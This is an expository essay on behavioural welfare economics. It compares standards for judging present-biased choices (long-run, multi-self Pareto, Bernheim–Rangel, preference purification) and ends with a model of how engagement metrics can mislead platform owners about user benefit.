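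An observer first has to decide what counts as a change of taste. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest imagining that somebody else makes the person's decision. Her hunger when she eats a snack affects how much she enjoys it, whoever chose it, while her hunger when she orders it a week ahead affects only the order. Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment included this second kind of hunger. Workers ordered unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, even when the delivery time was the same.

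### The case for the long-run standard

Economists who use the quasi-hyperbolic model often judge a person's choices by her own preferences with β set to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin did this when they measured the cost of procrastination. By this long-run standard, the woman should have waited, because 15 is more than 10. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Her choices follow the quasi-hyperbolic weights. On Sunday she gives Monday and Tuesday equal weight, but on Monday she gives Tuesday only 0.6 times the weight of Monday.
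2. The rewards are worth 10 and 15 to her when they arrive, whichever day she judges them from.
3. A benefit does her no more good because it arrives on the day she is choosing.
4. Her extra weight on the present is therefore no guide to what is best for her, and waiting is better.

The first two premises are factual, though hard to establish. The third is a claim about value, which data on her choices could not prove. It is attractive mainly because every day is the present once, so if she gives each day extra weight when it comes, her view of which days matter most keeps changing even though the days themselves have not changed.

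Bernheim and Rangel describe another defence of the long-run standard: people who choose in advance avoid the lapse of self-control that the reward's presence causes. They also describe the opposite view, that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. On that view, the long-run standard favours the person who plans over the person who acts, who has to go without the reward.

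We can't settle this by asking the woman which of her two choices should count. She would answer either before Monday, when the reward is still distant, as it was when she made her plan, or on Monday, when it is close, as it was when she changed her mind. Choosing which answer to trust would raise the same question again.

The third premise also seems to rule out too much. If the timing of a benefit makes no difference to how much good it does, then discounting next year's benefits at a constant rate is also a mistake, yet the long-run standard still discounts by δ. A defender could reply that constant discounting never makes a person's later choices conflict with her plans. But then the standard depends on the value of consistency, and consistency alone doesn't favour Sunday's ranking, because she would be just as consistent if she had planned to take the 10.

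### Requiring every self to agree

A more cautious standard treats a person on each day as a separate self. One option is better than another only if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the alternative. Economists call this multi-self Pareto optimality, after the similar standard for groups of people.

On Sunday she values the rewards at 6 and 9 and prefers to wait, but on Monday she values them at 10 and 9 and prefers not to. Neither option is better by the all-selves standard. All her selves would agree that she should wait only if Tuesday's reward were worth more than 10/0.6, or about 16.7. If it were worth 20, for example, she would value it at 12 on Monday.

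The all-selves standard favours neither the planner nor the person who acts, but some very strange plans can meet it. Economists usually apply it by assuming that each self cares only about the present and the future. The self on the last day of her life would therefore like to have saved everything until then. Any other plan would be worse for that self, so under this standard no change would improve on spending nothing until the last day. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this is true even when β = 1, which describes an ordinary consistent person, who would think the plan absurd.

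One could assume instead that each self also cares about the past, but her choices can't show how much, because she can no longer change what she consumed last year.

### Keeping only the rankings that choices never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel's own approach ranks options by a person's choices, without dividing her into selves. They say that she *unambiguously* chooses one option over another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold in every situation the observer treats as relevant to her welfare, however the choice is timed or presented. An observer should respect these rankings and leave other pairs unranked.

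The approach works even if a person's choices go in a circle. The person who misjudges intervals prefers $30 now to $55 in six months, and the $55 to $100 in twelve months, but prefers the $100 to the $30. If she takes the $30 when all three are available, she unambiguously chooses the $30 over the $55 and the $55 over the $100, while the $30 and the $100 have no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that unambiguous rankings never form a circle. Also, in any choice that the observer treats as relevant, no other available option can rank above the one she chose.

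On Sunday the woman would commit herself to Tuesday's reward, but on Monday she takes Monday's reward, so her choices give no ranking here either. The approach differs from the all-selves standard when the wait is longer. The table shows how much a later reward must be worth to count as better than 10 on Monday, if β is 0.6 and she makes her first decision on Sunday.

| Wait after Monday | Long-run standard | All-selves standard | Bernheim and Rangel |
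|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | more than 10 | more than 16.7 | more than 16.7 |
| 2 days | more than 10 | more than 16.7 | more than 27.8 |
| 10 days | more than 10 | more than 16.7 | more than 1,654 |

The last column comes from a theorem about quasi-hyperbolic agents who correctly foresee their own choices. Such an agent unambiguously chooses one plan over another if the first is worth more to her at the start, even when the first plan's payoffs t periods away are weighted by (βδ)^t and the second plan's payoffs get her usual quasi-hyperbolic weights.

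The repeated β reflects how other options can lead her to a worse choice. Suppose she can have 10 on Monday or 20 on Wednesday. All her selves prefer the 20, and with only these options she would wait for it. Suppose she is also offered 13 on Tuesday. When Tuesday came she would take the 13, because she would then value the 20 at only 12. She knows this on Monday, when the 13 is worth 7.8 to her, so she takes the 10. By the all-selves standard, this is a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel rank neither the 10 nor the 20 above the other, because she chooses the 20 when only those two are available but the 10 when the 13 is added.

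Over long periods, Bernheim and Rangel's approach leaves almost everything unranked. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, a reward that comes a year after another must be about 135 million times as large to rank above it. They acknowledge that the approach may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement.

They therefore consider ignoring decisions a person makes in stages and keeping only those in which she settles the whole plan at once. If she is dividing her wealth between periods, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the first date. Only her first self can choose between plans that differ in the first period, so no later choice can contradict hers. When the first period is short, this approach gives nearly the same answer as the long-run standard.

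But the first self has this authority only because the analyst started the model on that day. If the model started on Monday, no earlier choice would count, and the woman would unambiguously choose the 10 over the 15. Ignoring decisions made in stages doesn't resolve her original case either, because she makes the whole decision at once whether she commits herself on Sunday or chooses on Monday.

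### When the choice rests on a poor forecast

Bernheim and Rangel would also set aside mistaken choices. They count a choice as a mistake if a person makes it because she misunderstands her options and chooses differently when she understands them. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Nobody concludes that these visitors want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel would identify such mistakes using other evidence, such as tests of what people know or measurements of brain activity.

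Gabaix and Laibson similarly argue that discounting caused by poor foresight has no normative weight, because it would disappear if people were fully informed. The woman values Tuesday's reward at 9 only because she can't tell that it will be worth 15, so her true preference is to wait.

They conclude that helping people forecast better is desirable, and cite an experiment by Liebman and Luttmer (2015) that taught older workers how delaying retirement increases their Social Security payments. A year later, the share of people working was four percentage points higher. A decision people make after learning the facts is better evidence of what they want than one they make without them, though this result doesn't prove that the extra work made anyone better off.

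The claim is convincing for an agent whose only problem is poor foresight, but Gabaix and Laibson accept that real people may also have present bias. If the woman had both problems, she would value Tuesday's reward at 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Learning its true worth would raise that value to 9, and she would still take the 10. The observer would have removed poor foresight as a cause of her impatience but would still have to decide whether her present bias should count as part of her true preferences.

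Better information can also favour the sooner reward. If Tuesday's reward were really worth only 8, her plan to wait for it would be the mistake. The relevant choice is the one she would make if she knew both values. Neither of her actual choices shows this, because on Sunday she has a poor idea of both rewards and on Monday she sees only one clearly.

When all of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who understand their options, here perhaps people who have had both rewards before. This works only if their tastes match the person's own, which is easier to believe about avoiding traffic than about choosing how to spend a weekend.

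### Whether a consistent person lies underneath

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that people often have no true preferences underneath their mistakes, although all attempts to correct those mistakes seem to assume they do. They criticise economists who try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, an approach the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. In their view, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

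Their main example is Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine giving Joe perfect information, reasoning, memory and self-control without changing anything else about him. He would then know how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination. He may still take whichever is displayed more prominently, in which case removing his errors has not revealed a hidden preference.

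The same argument applies to the woman and her rewards. Perfect self-control would let her carry out whatever she decided, but it wouldn't settle how much weight she should give to Monday. Anyone who says she took the 10 because she lacked self-control is assuming that she really judged the 15 to be better.

The objection is weaker when there is an independent measure of success. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has made a mistake. Anyone who accepts too little in Enke and colleagues' shrinking task, where both payments are immediate, has also made one. Infante and colleagues also think it may be reasonable to say that a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit has a far-sighted side and an impulsive one. The smoker who wants to quit is a similar case, since her attempts are evidence of her preference and it doesn't have to be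 assumed.

One reply is that an observer can judge welfare without looking for hidden objectives behind people's choices. Bernheim defends his approach with Rangel this way, since it defines welfare by what people choose. When he and Rangel set aside the pedestrian's choice, they say only that the pedestrian misunderstood the options. This reply works for mistakes about facts, but it wouldn't justify setting aside the woman's choice on Monday, because she fully understood both options.

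Another reply is that purified preferences need not come from an inner reasoner. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can ask what the person's preferences would be if they were coherent, without claiming that some part of her already has those preferences.

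That avoids the psychological objection, but there may be more than one way to make her preferences coherent. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, who found that his own choices between two pairs of gambles violated his axioms. He decided which of a simpler pair he preferred, then changed one of his original choices to match. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. The woman could likewise become coherent either by planning to take the 10 or by waiting for the 15.

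Hausman's view is closer to his critics' than this dispute might suggest. He defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, and he doesn't claim that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options. In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to him published the same year, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

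They also offer economists a more modest option, which they call regularisation. Someone deciding for another person may need a consistent set of preferences, and can construct one without claiming to have discovered it. For example, a pension adviser might set β to 1 because a retirement plan requires a stable way of comparing years. The adviser would then have to defend this choice as a useful convention, and could no longer tell clients that it reflects what they really want.

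### When people use something more and benefit less

Observers who infer preferences directly from behaviour also adopt a standard for which preferences count as the true ones, often without noticing. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model an online platform whose owners want to make users happy but can measure only how long they stay. The owners assume that users who stay longer benefit more from the platform.

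The model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Viewing an item, such as a post or a video, takes time that the user could have spent on something worth 1. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

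A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the user gets nothing of value but keeps going until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth 1. On average,

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

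System 2 decides whether to visit at all, and it stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows what happens when v is 1.5.

| Content | Items per visit | Net benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish: q = 0.9, p = 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish still: q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Most moreish that users accept: q = 0.9, p = 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer: q = 0.933, p = 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

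The last two rows look the same to the platform's owners because both show visits of 15 items, but users get nothing from their visits in one case and more than they did at the start in the other. If the owners keep making the content more moreish, they will see visits lengthen from 10 items to 15 and then stop, as users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness can change, the content that maximises use always leaves users with a net benefit of zero.

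Moreish content can benefit users if it is also more valuable. Suppose q is still 0.9 but v is now 1.5 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, visits lengthen from 10 items to 11 and the benefit rises from 5 to 6. After that, visits keep getting longer while the benefit falls, reaching zero at about 18.6 items. Longer visits are therefore a sign of greater benefit only up to 11 items, and that turning point can't be identified from the length of a visit.

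These results depend on which system's utility counts as the user's benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Each item can also give system 1 some utility, but the model doesn't count this as a benefit to the user. Someone who thinks that people appreciate pleasure properly only in the moment would want to include it, and might not agree that the last few videos were a waste of time.

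Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were induced to stop using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This fits their model, but we would also expect it if the platform's owners cared more about advertising revenue than about users. A direct test would be to make content more moreish without changing its value to system 2, then check whether people stay longer on each visit but become more likely to quit.
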